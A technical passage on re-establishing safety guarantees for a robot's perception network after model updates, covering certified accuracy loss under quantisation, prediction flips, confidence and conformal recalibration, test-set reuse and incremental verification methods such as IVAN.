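Without a bound, even a small update may not preserve the guarantee, and measurements give reasons to doubt that it does. In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) examined networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They trained some of them with SABR, an established method for making networks whose robustness a verifier can prove, and then rounded the weights to 8-bit integers. Rounding moves each weight by at most half the spacing between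 permitted values. The table compares ordinary accuracy with certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no perturbation of the given size changes the answer.

| Images and size of perturbation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Certified before | Certified after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 99.2% | 93.5% | 98.2% | 56.1% |
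| Digits, 0.3 | 98.8% | 88.3% | 93.4% | 15.2% |
| Photographs, 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.3% | 62.8% | 17.9% |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 52.4% | 42.2% | 35.1% | 1.1% |

In each case, ordinary accuracy fell by 6 to 11 percentage points, while certified accuracy fell by 34 to 78. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have badly underestimated the loss in certified accuracy.

The exact sizes of these losses may not be reliable, because Xu and Singh ran SABR themselves as a comparison for their own method. Even rounding to 16 bits, normally a gentle change, cut certified accuracy on the digits from 98.2% to 81.1%. One of their pruning results also shows a certified accuracy of 95.73% and an ordinary accuracy of 94.85%, which is impossible, since a certified prediction has to be correct. Networks that they trained with rounding in mind did much better, and their own method lost only about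 2.5 points of certified accuracy on the digits at the smaller perturbation. The harm from compression evidently depends on how the network was trained, so a result for one network is a poor guide to another.

Compression can also make more predictions provable. *Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2022) argues that removing weights can do this by tightening the bounds a verifier computes. In one of Xu and Singh's photograph networks, certified accuracy rose from 61.9% to 64.7% after they removed 70% of the weights in each layer. Even when the total rises, some images may have lost their certificates while others gained one, and only a new run of the verifier shows which.

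Individual predictions can change in the same way. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test inputs that are negative flips. Some later work, including *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), divides instead by the number of inputs the old model got right, which gives a higher figure for the same update.

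Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, link these flips to the existence of many models that fit the same data almost equally well but disagree on particular inputs. An update may replace one such model with another. Training methods can reduce the number of negative flips, but *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) found it infeasible to eliminate them completely, even between successive passes through a small dataset while training a single model.

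Some of the largest measured rates come from language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates of more than 60% for some updates, although summarisation tasks raise the count because a slight drop in a continuous score can count as a flip. It also found more flips where the new version's performance gain was smaller, so a modest change in the average score doesn't show that individual answers have stayed the same. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested whether signals available when a model answers can help predict which answers an update will spoil, and found none that does so universally. Language models are very different from a five-input collision classifier, so these rates may not carry over, but an update to the classifier can still cause flips.

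The effect of an update on a guarantee also depends on which predictions flip. Suppose an update only makes the robot's network miss about 1,550 more of the 5,621 collision courses in the test set. This changes 3.2% of the test predictions, and with the old controller the probability of a collision-free trip drops from 0.972 to just under 0.9. If the same number of flips had turned harmless encounters into false alarms, the probability would have dropped to 0.971.

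## Measuring the new model's errors

Whether an update has broken a guarantee depends on which predictions changed, and engineers can find that out only by measuring the new network's errors separately for each true class. They first fix the weights in the exact form that will run on the robot, because rounding them to 8 bits after the measurement would produce a different network with its own error rates. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights file that changes if any weight changes, lets anybody confirm later that the robot is running the network the engineers measured. Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis (2026), in *Replicable Conformal Prediction*, take the same precaution with the function that scores a model's predictions.

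Next, the engineers confirm that the test data still represent the operational design domain and that the new network did not train on them. To check that the data are representative, the engineers can compare the speeds, distances and light in the test set with those in recent records of operation. Fine-tuning on examples from service makes it easy for the training and test data to overlap. Two camera images taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so a network that trained on one has in effect seen the other. Dividing the data by journey instead of by image avoids this.

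They then refit the run-time checks to the new network and run both on every test input. They must refit the temperature scaling on data from outside the test set, or the confidence check could look more informative than it is.

They use the results to rebuild the confusion matrices and the probabilities for the Markov chain, exactly as they did for the old network. They need no new labels while the test set remains valid, because a label records whether a vehicle was on a collision course, which does not depend on the network.

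### Confidence bounds

The new rates are still only estimates. If a network gets a share p of n independent test cases right, an approximate 95% interval for the true share is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

In the one-waypoint example, the retrained network detected 55% of 5,621 collision courses, which gives an interval of about ±1.3 percentage points. The old controller needed a detection rate of at least 57.2%, so the new rate is too low even at the top of its interval.

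If a network detected 58% of collision courses, its measured rate would give a 0.902 probability of a collision-free trip, just above the required 0.9. But its interval would run from 56.7% to 59.3%, and at the lower end the probability is 0.899, so the engineers could not claim the guarantee from this test. They would need about 15,500 collision courses, nearly three times as many, before a measured 58% could rule out a true rate below 57.2%. Alternatively, they could choose controller parameters that make the robot wait more.

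A guarantee computed from the lower end of an interval contains two probabilities with different meanings. In "With 95% confidence, the robot has a probability of at least 0.9 of completing its trip without a collision", the 95% describes the test, which could have drawn an unrepresentative sample, and the 0.9 describes the robot's trips. Only more test data can reduce the remaining 5%, so running the robot for longer does not help.

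The formula above is unreliable when errors are very rare. Cleaveland and colleagues instead use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution. The upper end of a 95% interval is the true error rate at which the observed count or a lower one would occur only 2.5% of the time. They chose this method because its 95% intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

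Intervals for several rates also have to hold at the same time. With one run-time check, the robot's Markov chain contains eight probabilities estimated from the test. If each had its own 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval missed the true value could be as high as 40%, because the chance of any of several failures is at most the sum of their individual chances (the union bound). Dividing the permitted 5% by eight keeps the overall chance of a miss to at most 5%. Each interval then has a confidence of 99.4% and is about 1.4 times as wide.

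### What to give the synthesis tool

DeepDECS puts the measured frequencies, known as point estimates, into the Markov chain. This is the simplest input and is reasonable when the test set is large and the controller meets the requirement by a wide margin. For the network that detects 58% of collision courses, point estimates would lead the engineers to accept a controller that may not meet the requirement.

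When the inputs are intervals, the controller parameters must satisfy the requirement for every combination of rates within them. The worst combination for the waypoint robot is easy to find, because collision risk rises as the network detects fewer collision courses or recognises fewer harmless encounters. In a larger model, it may be unclear which end of each interval is more dangerous. Engineers can then use an interval Markov decision process, in which a transition probability may take any value within a stated range. The model checker PRISM can find the worst case over all the ranges.

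An interval around an average error rate can mislead if the rate varies with the situation. Cleaveland and colleagues studied a car that brakes automatically for a stationary obstacle. In one of their tests, a simulated detector's success rate falls smoothly with distance, from 62% at 30 metres to 50% at 35 metres and 38% at 40 metres. If engineers grouped all readings between 30 and 40 metres, then with unlimited data the interval would shrink to the group's average of 50%, which is wrong at both ends of the range.

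Their conservative perception model therefore widens each interval. They divide the distances into groups, compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each group, and fit a logistic regression, a simple S-shaped curve, to all the data. They then take the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values within each group, subtract it from the lower end of that group's interval, and add it to the upper end. Narrower groups need less widening, but they contain fewer readings, so their Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider to begin with.

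Cleaveland and colleagues also tried this in the driving simulator CARLA with YOLO11, a widely used object detector. They collected 181,000 readings from 500 approaches to a parked car, then ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of those runs. The widened intervals gave a range of safety probabilities that agreed with this result for every group width they tried. Confidence intervals without widening did so only when the groups were narrow, and point estimates never did.

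The method's proof assumes that the fitted curve captures at least as much variation within each group as actually exists. Cleaveland and colleagues found this largely true in their own cases but have not shown that it holds in general. The binomial intervals also assume that the readings are independent, but the 181,000 readings come from 500 approaches, or about 360 from each. Neighbouring images in one approach probably share their errors, so the intervals may be too narrow. An engineer could count approaches instead of images, but the intervals would then be far wider.

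For the waypoint robot, the average rate is enough if the test set has the same mix of encounters as operation, because the Markov chain draws each encounter independently. It is not enough for the braking car, because the car passes through the distances in order and needs to detect the obstacle while it still has room to stop.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises earlier work that combines perception networks with probabilistic models, including that of Watson and colleagues, for often failing to provide guarantees that hold with a finite amount of test data. Remedies include confidence intervals and conformal prediction, which the paper favours.

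### Recalibrating conformal prediction

A system that uses conformal prediction needs a new threshold after every update. Suppose the engineers want 90% coverage and have a calibration set of 1,000 labelled examples that the new network did not train on. They run the new network on all 1,000 and recompute each example's score, which is one minus the probability the network gives to the correct class. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank 1,001 × 0.9, rounded up, which is the 901st. They replace the old threshold with this one at the same moment they replace the network.

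The procedure works because a new input's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 positions among the calibration scores. The probability that it is at or below the 901st smallest is therefore 901/1,001, just over 90%. The argument applies only if the same network produced all the scores. The old threshold was set by rank among the old network's scores, and the new network's scores may be distributed quite differently.

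Suppose the old threshold was 0.7, so that the system returned every class with a probability of at least 0.3. The retrained network is right 79% of the time, but it is so overconfident that whenever it is wrong, it gives the correct class a probability below 0.3. With the old threshold, each set would contain only the class the network predicts, and coverage would be 79% instead of 90%. An update that made the network less confident would instead make the sets larger than necessary.

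### Coverage of the threshold in use

A correctly recalibrated threshold may still cover fewer than 90% of future inputs. The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, but a robot in service uses the threshold from only one of them. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the average would describe a system whose operators constantly recalibrated it on fresh data. Hospitals are more likely to calibrate once and use the result for many patients.

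One test used images of nine types of colon tissue. With calibration sets of only 10 images, 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%, although the average over all sets was above the 90% target. This agrees with theory. With 10 examples, the threshold for 90% coverage is the largest of the 10 scores, so coverage falls below 85% only if all 10 scores come from the lowest 85% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. With 200 images, shortfalls this large disappeared.

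Papamichalis and colleagues give the general rule that, if no two scores are equal, coverage with n calibration examples and a threshold at rank k follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With the threshold at the 901st of 1,000 scores, mean coverage is 90.0% and the standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points. Almost half of all calibration sets would give less than 90% coverage, and about one in twenty less than 88.4%.

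Engineers who need a guarantee about the specific threshold in use can choose a higher rank. With 1,000 examples, a threshold set at the 916th smallest score covers at least 90% of inputs with 95% confidence. Its average coverage is 91.5%, so the sets are somewhat larger. With 10 examples, no rank is high enough, since even the largest score has only a 65% chance of covering at least 90% of inputs.

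In *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?*, Balinsky and Balinsky (2025) obtain a guarantee for a single calibration set differently, by bounding the network's average score instead of using a rank. On 5,000 small photographs the average was 0.158, and adding a margin of 0.02 gave an upper bound of 0.178 that holds with 98% confidence. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative score with an average of at most 0.178 exceeds 0.89 at most 20% of the time, so a threshold of 0.89 gives at least 80% coverage. This guarantee is weak, since the network's single best answer was right for 86% of the test images. It also applies only to future inputs to the same network, because an update changes the average score.

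### Using one test set for many updates

A team that retrains its network every week will want to reuse the same labelled test set. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) worked out how large such a set must be. Their program, ease.ml/ci, tests each new version of a model automatically, as software companies do with ordinary code.

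The calculation starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent test cases, each either right or wrong, the chance that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a permitted failure probability δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

With an error ε of one percentage point and a δ of 0.001, the numerator is 6.908 and the denominator is 0.0002, so one network needs 34,539 test cases.

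Suppose the team tests 32 networks and wants all 32 results to be within the permitted error with the same overall confidence. If it fixed the networks in advance, it can apply the union bound and divide δ by 32. The numerator becomes ln(32,000), or 10.374, and the test set grows by only about half, to 51,868 cases.

The team is more likely to look at each result before training the next network. Each result then affects what the team builds next, and later networks may begin to fit the peculiarities of the test set. Renggli and colleagues handle this by counting the possible sequences of results. If the team learns only whether each network passed, 32 tests can produce at most 2³² sequences. Provided the team's decisions depend on nothing else about the test data, each sequence leads to one particular next network, so dividing δ by 2³² covers every network the team could submit. The numerator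 is then 32 × ln 2 + ln(1,000), or 29.089, and the test set needs 145,443 cases.

| How the team tests its networks | Failure probability allowed per network | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.001 | 34,539 |
| 32 networks, fixed in advance | 0.001/32 | 51,868 |
| Up to 32 networks, with a new test set as soon as one passes | 0.001/32 | 51,868 per test set |
| 32 networks, each chosen after seeing earlier passes and fails | 0.001/2³² | 145,443 |
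| 32 networks, with a fresh test set for each | 0.001/32 | About 1.66 million in total |

Replacing the test set at the first pass keeps the number low because every earlier result on that set must have been a fail. This suits a team that expects most candidates to fail. Another option is to prevent the results from influencing the next network by sending them to someone outside the development team. When a test set reaches its limit, ease.ml/ci raises an alarm, and the developers can then use the old set for their own experiments.

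The figure of 145,443 assumes that developers see only the pass or fail result. If they also see the measured accuracy or the inputs that the network got wrong, far more than 2³² histories are possible and the calculation no longer applies. Engineers investigating a failed update can safely examine its errors on a second labelled set kept for that purpose.

A probability bound on system behaviour needs this precision for each error rate, not for overall accuracy. For the robot's detection rate, n is the number of collision courses in the test, which is 5,621. With a δ of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 2.5 percentage points for one network, 3.0 for 32 networks fixed in advance and 5.1 for 32 chosen after seeing earlier results. In the last case, a network would have to detect 62.3% of the collision courses in the test for the engineers to claim a true rate of 57.2%.

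Hoeffding's inequality is convenient because it works for any true rate, but its bound is equally wide for all rates, even though those near 0 or 1 can be estimated more precisely than those near a half. For the old network's miss rate of 9.5%, a binomial bound with the same δ is about half as wide. Engineers can use it with the same divisions of δ.

### Reusing and choosing calibration sets

Engineers can reuse a calibration set for a new network if nobody used it, directly or indirectly, to build that network. They recompute the scores with the new network, and the argument about ranks still holds. The argument fails if they train the network on the calibration examples, because it will probably give those examples unusually low scores.

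Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, calculated how far coverage can fall when calibration cases are reused. They studied a sequence of decisions about stock levels rather than model releases, but the same problem arises because they refit the scoring function at each stage using earlier calibration cases. In the worst case, every reused case has a low score and takes up a place in the ranking without adding information. If u cases are reused, f are fresh and the threshold is at rank r, coverage can fall to (r − u)/(f + 1).

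If 500 of the 1,000 calibration examples had been in the training data, the threshold at rank 901 would guarantee only 401/501, or about 80%. The engineers could restore 90% by moving to rank 951. If all 1,000 examples had been in the training data, no finite threshold would provide a guarantee, whatever the network.

Yang and colleagues recommend using a fresh set of cases after each refit. In their simulation of a three-stage supply chain, this gave 81.98% coverage against a target of 81.82%. They also describe an option that needs fewer new cases, which is to reuse cases as long as the scoring functions do not depend on them and replace them once a refit has used them. For perception models, this would mean keeping a calibration set through several updates and replacing it once it has influenced training.

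Repeated calibration can also lead to error or cheating. A lower threshold gives smaller, more convenient prediction sets, so a team that calibrates several times may be tempted to keep the lowest one. Papamichalis and colleagues simulated a developer who draws 20 calibration sets and keeps the one with the lowest coverage. Average coverage was 89.2%, compared with 90.0% for an honest calibration. An auditor who checked only that the threshold was possible would not notice the difference.

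The loss is about 1.9 standard deviations of the coverage, so it is greater for smaller calibration sets. With 1,000 examples, the same selection would lower average coverage to about 88.2%. An engineer can unintentionally make the same kind of selection on a smaller scale by rerunning a calibration because the first threshold "looked too high" and stopping when it looks right.

Their remedy is to set a grid of permitted thresholds in advance, with a random starting point, and round each calibrated threshold up to the next grid value. Different calibration sets then usually give the same threshold, so the developer has little to choose from. Rounding up never reduces coverage. When they allowed two calibrations a 10% chance of disagreeing, the threshold the developer selected had 91.7% coverage, above the target.

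The sets become larger. On ImageNet photographs, for instance, they grew by 17%, and with only 800 calibration examples of handwritten digits they more than tripled. A small team may find it more practical to specify the calibration set before running the new network on it, calibrate once and keep a record.

### The cost of labels and the problem of rare classes

Measuring an updated network on an existing test set takes only computing time. Replacing the set takes more work, and engineers have to do it when conditions have changed, developers have seen the set, or it has been used for too many updates. Renggli and colleagues assume that a person can label a simple example in two seconds. At that rate, one person would need three and a half working days for 51,868 labels and ten for 145,443. A simulator can label collision courses automatically because it computes both vehicles' paths, but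 a person would need much longer than two seconds to judge whether a real driver was attentive.

When an update changes few predictions, engineers can skip most of the labelling. If the old and new networks give the same answer for an input, both are right or both are wrong, so only the inputs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy and need labels. For updates that change at most 10% of predictions, Renggli and colleagues calculate that a team needs about 21,900 unlabelled inputs and 2,188 labels to measure the difference to within one percentage point, with a failure probability of 0.0001. The labelling takes about three hours at five seconds per label.

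They tried a related way to reduce labelling on eight successive models from a competition to classify emotions in text messages. Plain Hoeffding bounds would have required 44,268 labelled examples to test whether each model improved on the last, with a tolerance of two points. Because successive models differed on at most 10% of their predictions, the 5,509 examples the organisers had published were enough. All versions of the test selected the seventh model rather than the eighth, in agreement with the models' accuracy on the test data.

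This saving has limits for a safety guarantee. The current ease.ml/ci conditions cover the accuracy of the old and new models and the share of predictions that changed, but they do not treat classes separately. An update that changes 3.2% of the robot's predictions would pass a condition allowing 10%, yet in the previous section's example, changes on that scale broke the guarantee. The engineers would have to sort the disagreements by true class and add the changes to the old error rates, which must still be correct for the fresh data.

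Errors on rare classes are harder to measure because examples take longer to collect. Collision courses make up 11.5% of the robot's test data, so collecting 34,539 of them would take about 300,000 encounters. Engineers can deliberately collect or simulate more, as long as the added cases are typical of those the robot meets. A simulator that produced only fast, head-on approaches would give a precise error rate for those approaches, but not for the full range of collision courses the robot meets.

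A perfect score on a small class is weak evidence of a low error rate. If a driver-monitoring network recognises all 100 sleeping drivers in its test set, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still about 3%. The "rule of three" gives this bound by dividing three by the number of cases when none has failed. Showing that the network misses fewer than one sleeping driver in a thousand would take about 3,000 examples without a miss.

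Run-time checks split an already rare class into smaller groups. The old network predicted "no collision course" for 180 collision courses that then passed the confidence check. In these cases, the robot's best controller drives into danger. The measured rate is 3.2%, with a 95% interval of about half a percentage point either way, or one-seventh of the rate.

Conformal prediction can protect a rare class if the engineers compute a separate threshold for each class from that class's calibration examples. The system then includes a class in its prediction set when the class's score is at or below its own threshold. This prevents the sets from reaching 90% coverage by covering only the harmless encounters, but each class needs enough examples of its own. The rank formula used by Yang and colleagues implies that a finite threshold requires at least nine examples of the class for 90% coverage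 and 99 for 99% coverage. With fewer, the system has to include the class in every prediction set.

Mouzouni's method gives a conformal guarantee for a language model after a person confirms or rejects the model's most frequent answer to just 50 to 100 questions. The guarantee is again an average over calibration sets. With 50 judgements and a true success rate of 95%, the measured rate would typically vary by about six points in either direction, which is too much to compare two versions of a good model.

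### A changed model or changed data

Renggli and colleagues distinguish testing different models on the same test set from testing the same model on data from different times. Their program does only the first, so it cannot detect that conditions have changed since the test set was collected.

A change in the data can break a guarantee even without a model update. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease from an Indian hospital's records, then applied them to patients in Boston without changing the models or their conformal thresholds. Coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25%, against a target of 90%.

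This test was more extreme than an ordinary change of hospital, so the size of the fall doesn't show what such a change would do. The second group had only 97 patients, and 24% of them had the disease, compared with 62.5% of the first group. It also lacked 7 of the 24 measurements, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the Indian data. One model had also missed the target on the original data, at 80%. Chance could explain that shortfall, since there were 60 calibration patients and 61 test patients. Eniolade attributes it to the model's poorly calibrated probabilities, but conformal coverage doesn't depend on good probabilities.

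After an update, both the model and the data may have changed. Engineers can separate the effects by running the old and new networks on both the old test set and a fresh one. If the old network's error rates are the same on both sets, the data have probably not changed in a way that matters to it, and any difference in the new network's results comes from the update. If the old network does worse on the fresh data, the old test set no longer represents operating conditions, so a good result on it cannot support the new guarantee.

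The renewed guarantee uses only the new network's errors on the fresh data. Those data often have to come from a short period of recent operation, so there may be few of them. For example, if a quarter of the 1,000 encounters in Fan and Lin's monitoring window were collision courses, and the network detected 90% of them, the 95% interval on its detection rate would be almost four percentage points either way. The engineers must then either wait for more data, while the robot runs on a guarantee they no longer trust, or synthesise a more cautious controller from the wide intervals.

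## Re-verifying the network without starting from scratch

Measured error rates are enough for the waypoint robot's guarantee, but some guarantees also rely on a verifier's proof that the network itself has a certain property. For example, an engineer might want proof that the robot's network raises an alarm for every vehicle that is very close and heading straight for the robot. The ACAS Xu networks have to satisfy similar properties. After an update, the engineer must prove each property again for the new weights.

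DeepDECS avoids this step because it checks robustness only at run time, for each reading as it arrives.

### Branch and bound

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves a property or finds an input that violates it. Most complete verifiers use a method called branch and bound. The engineer writes the property as a number that must never be negative, such as the network's score for "collision course" minus its score for "no collision course". The verifier then computes a lower bound on this number over the whole region of inputs. If the bound is zero or more, the property holds. If it is negative, either the network violates the property somewhere or the bound is too loose.

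Bounds are loose because of the network's ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If a unit's input has the same sign throughout the region, the verifier can represent the unit exactly. Otherwise, it replaces the unit with straight lines that enclose all its possible outputs, and the resulting error grows from layer to layer.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these lines. The verifier derives a linear function of the network's inputs that is never greater than the true output. The minimum of this function over a box of inputs is easy to find by setting every input with a positive coefficient to its lowest value and every one with a negative coefficient to its highest.

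When the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem in two and bounds each part separately. In a small example from Wei and Liu (2021), *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, a network's single input lies between −5 and 3, and its output must stay between −2 and 12. Bounding the full input range gives outputs from 0 to 13, which is too wide to prove the property. Splitting the range at −1 gives outputs from 2 to 10 for the lower part and from 0 to 5 for the upper part, so the property holds.

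Splitting the inputs works well for a network like the robot's, which has only five. An image has thousands, so verifiers for vision networks usually split on a ReLU unit instead. The unit's input is negative in one subproblem and non-negative in the other, so the verifier can treat that unit exactly in both.

The search continues until the verifier has proved every subproblem or found a real violation. In the worst case it has to consider all 2ⁿ combinations of signs for n undecided units. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so trying every combination would be impossible. In practice a verifier needs far fewer splits if it chooses them well, and it can take good splits from an old proof.

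Branch and bound can also check a barrier certificate. Li and colleagues combine the controller, the dynamics and the certificate into a single expression whose sign the verifier must determine. If an update changes a neural controller, an engineer can therefore test the existing certificate with the updated controller before looking for a new one.

### Starting from the old proof

IVAN, an incremental verification tool built by Ugare and colleagues, saves the splits from the old proof as a tree. The root is the original problem, each split adds two branches, and the leaves are the subproblems that the verifier proved.

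Ugare and colleagues use an example network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and four ReLU units, r₁ to r₄. The property is that the output plus 14 is never negative. The first lower bound is −7, so the verifier splits on r₁ and then makes three more splits. The finished tree has nine nodes, five of them leaves, and the verifier computes a bound at each node. When they change the weights slightly and start from scratch, the verifier needs nine bounding steps again.

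IVAN can skip the four nodes that the verifier had to split. Their bounds were too loose for the old network and will probably be too loose for the new one. Starting from the five leaves reduces the work to five bounding steps.

IVAN reduces the number of bounding steps further by removing splits that did little to improve the bound. It scores each split by the smaller of the bound improvements in the two resulting subproblems. In the example, the split on r₁ scores badly, so IVAN deletes it along with one of the subtrees below it and attaches the other subtree to the root. It keeps the subtree whose top node had a bound closer to the root's, because the splits in that subtree are more likely to suit the root. The pruned tree has three leaves, and the verifier proves all three for the new network, using three bounding steps instead of nine.

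If the verifier could not prove one of these leaves, it would split that leaf further. To choose which unit to split next, IVAN combines the verifier's usual scoring rule with the average improvement each unit produced in the old proof.

### Why the new proof is still sound

IVAN uses the old tree only to determine how to divide the problem. It computes every bound at the leaves with the new weights.

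The division is valid for any weights because a unit's input is either negative or not, so the two sides of a split cover every case. Pruning preserves this coverage because it removes the condition on r₁, so each remaining leaf covers both signs of r₁. A poorly chosen tree can slow verification, but it cannot make a false property appear proved.

The architecture must stay the same because each split refers to a particular ReLU unit. Rounding, fine-tuning and pruning that sets individual weights to zero all keep the units in place. If engineers remove whole units or change the design, the tree refers to units that no longer exist. A tree of input splits refers only to ranges of the inputs, so in principle it could guide a proof for a different architecture, but Ugare and colleagues tested only networks with unchanged architectures.

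### How much time IVAN saves

Ugare and colleagues report average speedups of 2.4 times for networks trained on the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and 3.8 times for the ACAS Xu networks. The table gives their results for the image networks, after rounding and after random changes to every weight. A figure below 1 means IVAN was slower than starting from scratch.

| Network | Units | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding | Weights changed by 2% | By 5% | By 10% |
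|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, large | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, standard | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The ten rounding results have a geometric mean of 2.2, so the published 2.4 presumably comes from a different way of averaging.

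The gain shrinks as the weights change more, because the splits in the old tree are no longer the best ones for the new network. IVAN then starts with unhelpful splits and has to add useful ones below them. With changes of 10%, it was slower than a fresh search on four of the five networks. Ugare and colleagues regard even the 2% change as harsher than ordinary rounding, pruning or fine-tuning, since it alters every weight in the network. An engineer who is unsure how much an update has changed the network can run IVAN and a fresh search in parallel and stop when either finishes.

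Most of the saving comes from a few hard properties. The largest speedup, 43 times, was for a property of the small digit network that took 75.5 seconds from scratch and 1.7 seconds with IVAN. The search from scratch built a tree of 345 nodes, whereas IVAN bounded only 14 leaves. In the same test, 83 other properties gained little or nothing, but together they took IVAN only 16 seconds. Across the image networks, IVAN also settled 13 properties on which the ordinary verifier timed out, and it never timed out on one that the ordinary verifier settled.

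If the old network violated the property, there is no complete proof to reuse. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a search for this case, which would suit a network that engineers have just repaired. The search starts in the subproblem that contained the old violation. If the new network has no violation there, the search moves on to subproblems that the old search never finished, then to those the old search had proved safe. As with IVAN, the amount of computation saved depends on the size of the change.

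*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a later method by Zhang and colleagues. The method estimates how likely each part of the old tree is to contain a violation and uses the estimates to decide which parts the verifier needs to visit.

### Verifying a network that keeps changing

Some robots keep training their networks while in use, so the weights change every few moments. Wei and Liu argue that such a robot has to verify each new version before using its output, and they propose three ways to save time.

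One simple method is to reuse the branches from the previous check. The verifier divides the inputs as it did before and computes new bounds for each part. It looks for new splits only if the old ones leave too much of the input region unproved.

They also replace each weight with an interval. If a weight is −2, for example, the verifier can do its calculations for every value from −2.1 to −1.9. A proof for this "interval network" covers every network whose weights all lie within the intervals. After an update, the verifier only has to check that the new weights are still inside. Once a weight leaves its interval, the verifier can build a new interval network around the current weights in the background. Wider intervals allow more updates but make the bounds looser, and the proof fails if the intervals are too wide.

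If training changes only the last layer, the range of values entering that layer stays the same. The verifier can store this range for each branch and recompute only the final step.

Wei and Liu tested these methods on a network that predicts a person's movements from their recent velocity, checking whether the predicted speeds and accelerations stay within reasonable limits. They also tested an image classifier for robustness to small changes in the input pixels. The table gives the average time per check in seconds.

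| Method | Movement network, all layers updated | Movement network, last layer updated | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from scratch | 11.55 | 11.40 | 74.8 |
| Old branches | 3.90 | 3.94 | 24.3 |
| Old branches and intervals | 0.43 | 0.38 | 7.8 |
| Old branches, recomputing only the last layer | – | 0.47 | – |
| All three | – | 0.12 | – |

Combining all three methods makes the check about 94 times faster when only the last layer changes. But these updates were tiny, moving the weights by no more than about 0.0005 at each step. Wei and Liu set the intervals to five times the largest step. A night of retraining could move the weights much further, and intervals wide enough to cover that change might give bounds too loose to prove anything.

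The proofs are also incomplete. To measure coverage, Wei and Liu drew random inputs and counted how many fell in branches that the verifier had proved safe. For the movement network, coverage was about 94% when verifying from scratch and 93–94% with the faster methods. The faster methods therefore lost almost no coverage, but about 6% of the inputs had no proof in either case. A guarantee that depends on the property holding throughout the region would need more splitting, or a fallback for readings in the unproved part.

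Another way to reuse an old proof is to bound how far the outputs of the old and new networks can differ. Ugare and colleagues point to ReluDiff, a 2020 tool that computes such a bound for a network and an altered version of it. The bound is the τ in the earlier condition for an update that leaves predictions unchanged. ReluDiff splits on inputs, so it should suit the robot's classifier better than a network that reads images.

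### Learned conflicts apply only to the same network

A verifier can also record which combinations of unit states it has ruled out. Suppose it finds that no input in the region can violate the property while unit 3 is on and unit 7 is off. It can store this combination, called a conflict, and skip it in later searches. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows when skipping a stored conflict is sound.

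Their rule requires the new question to be about the same network, with its input region and its set of forbidden outputs each contained in the old one. A conflict found while testing robustness within a distance of 0.05 is therefore still valid at 0.02, because every input within 0.02 is also within 0.05. A conflict found at 0.02 may not hold at 0.05, because the larger region contains inputs that the verifier has not examined.

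The method does not cover changed weights because its proof relies on each input producing the same values inside the network as before. With new weights, an input that used to turn unit 7 on might turn it off and violate the property. A verifier that skipped this combination because of an old conflict could miss a real violation and report a false proof. IVAN avoids this problem because it reuses only the splits from the old search and proves every leaf again.

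After an update, engineers must therefore discard the old network's conflicts, but they can share new ones among their many questions about the new network. Elsaleh and colleagues did this when searching for the largest distance within which a digit classifier's prediction stays the same. The average time per image fell from 316 to 234 seconds, a speedup of 1.35 times. In a second test, on a safety certificate for a simulated spacecraft docking system, the verifier split difficult questions into smaller regions and reused the conflicts already found. This was 1.92 times faster than starting each region afresh.

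A related method stores a proof that covers only the later layers of the network. The verifier proves that whenever the values at some layer lie within certain ranges, called a template, the remaining layers give the right answer. If the values for another question fall inside those ranges, the verifier can stop at that layer. After an update, it has to prove the template again for the new later layers, but one such proof may then be enough for many questions.

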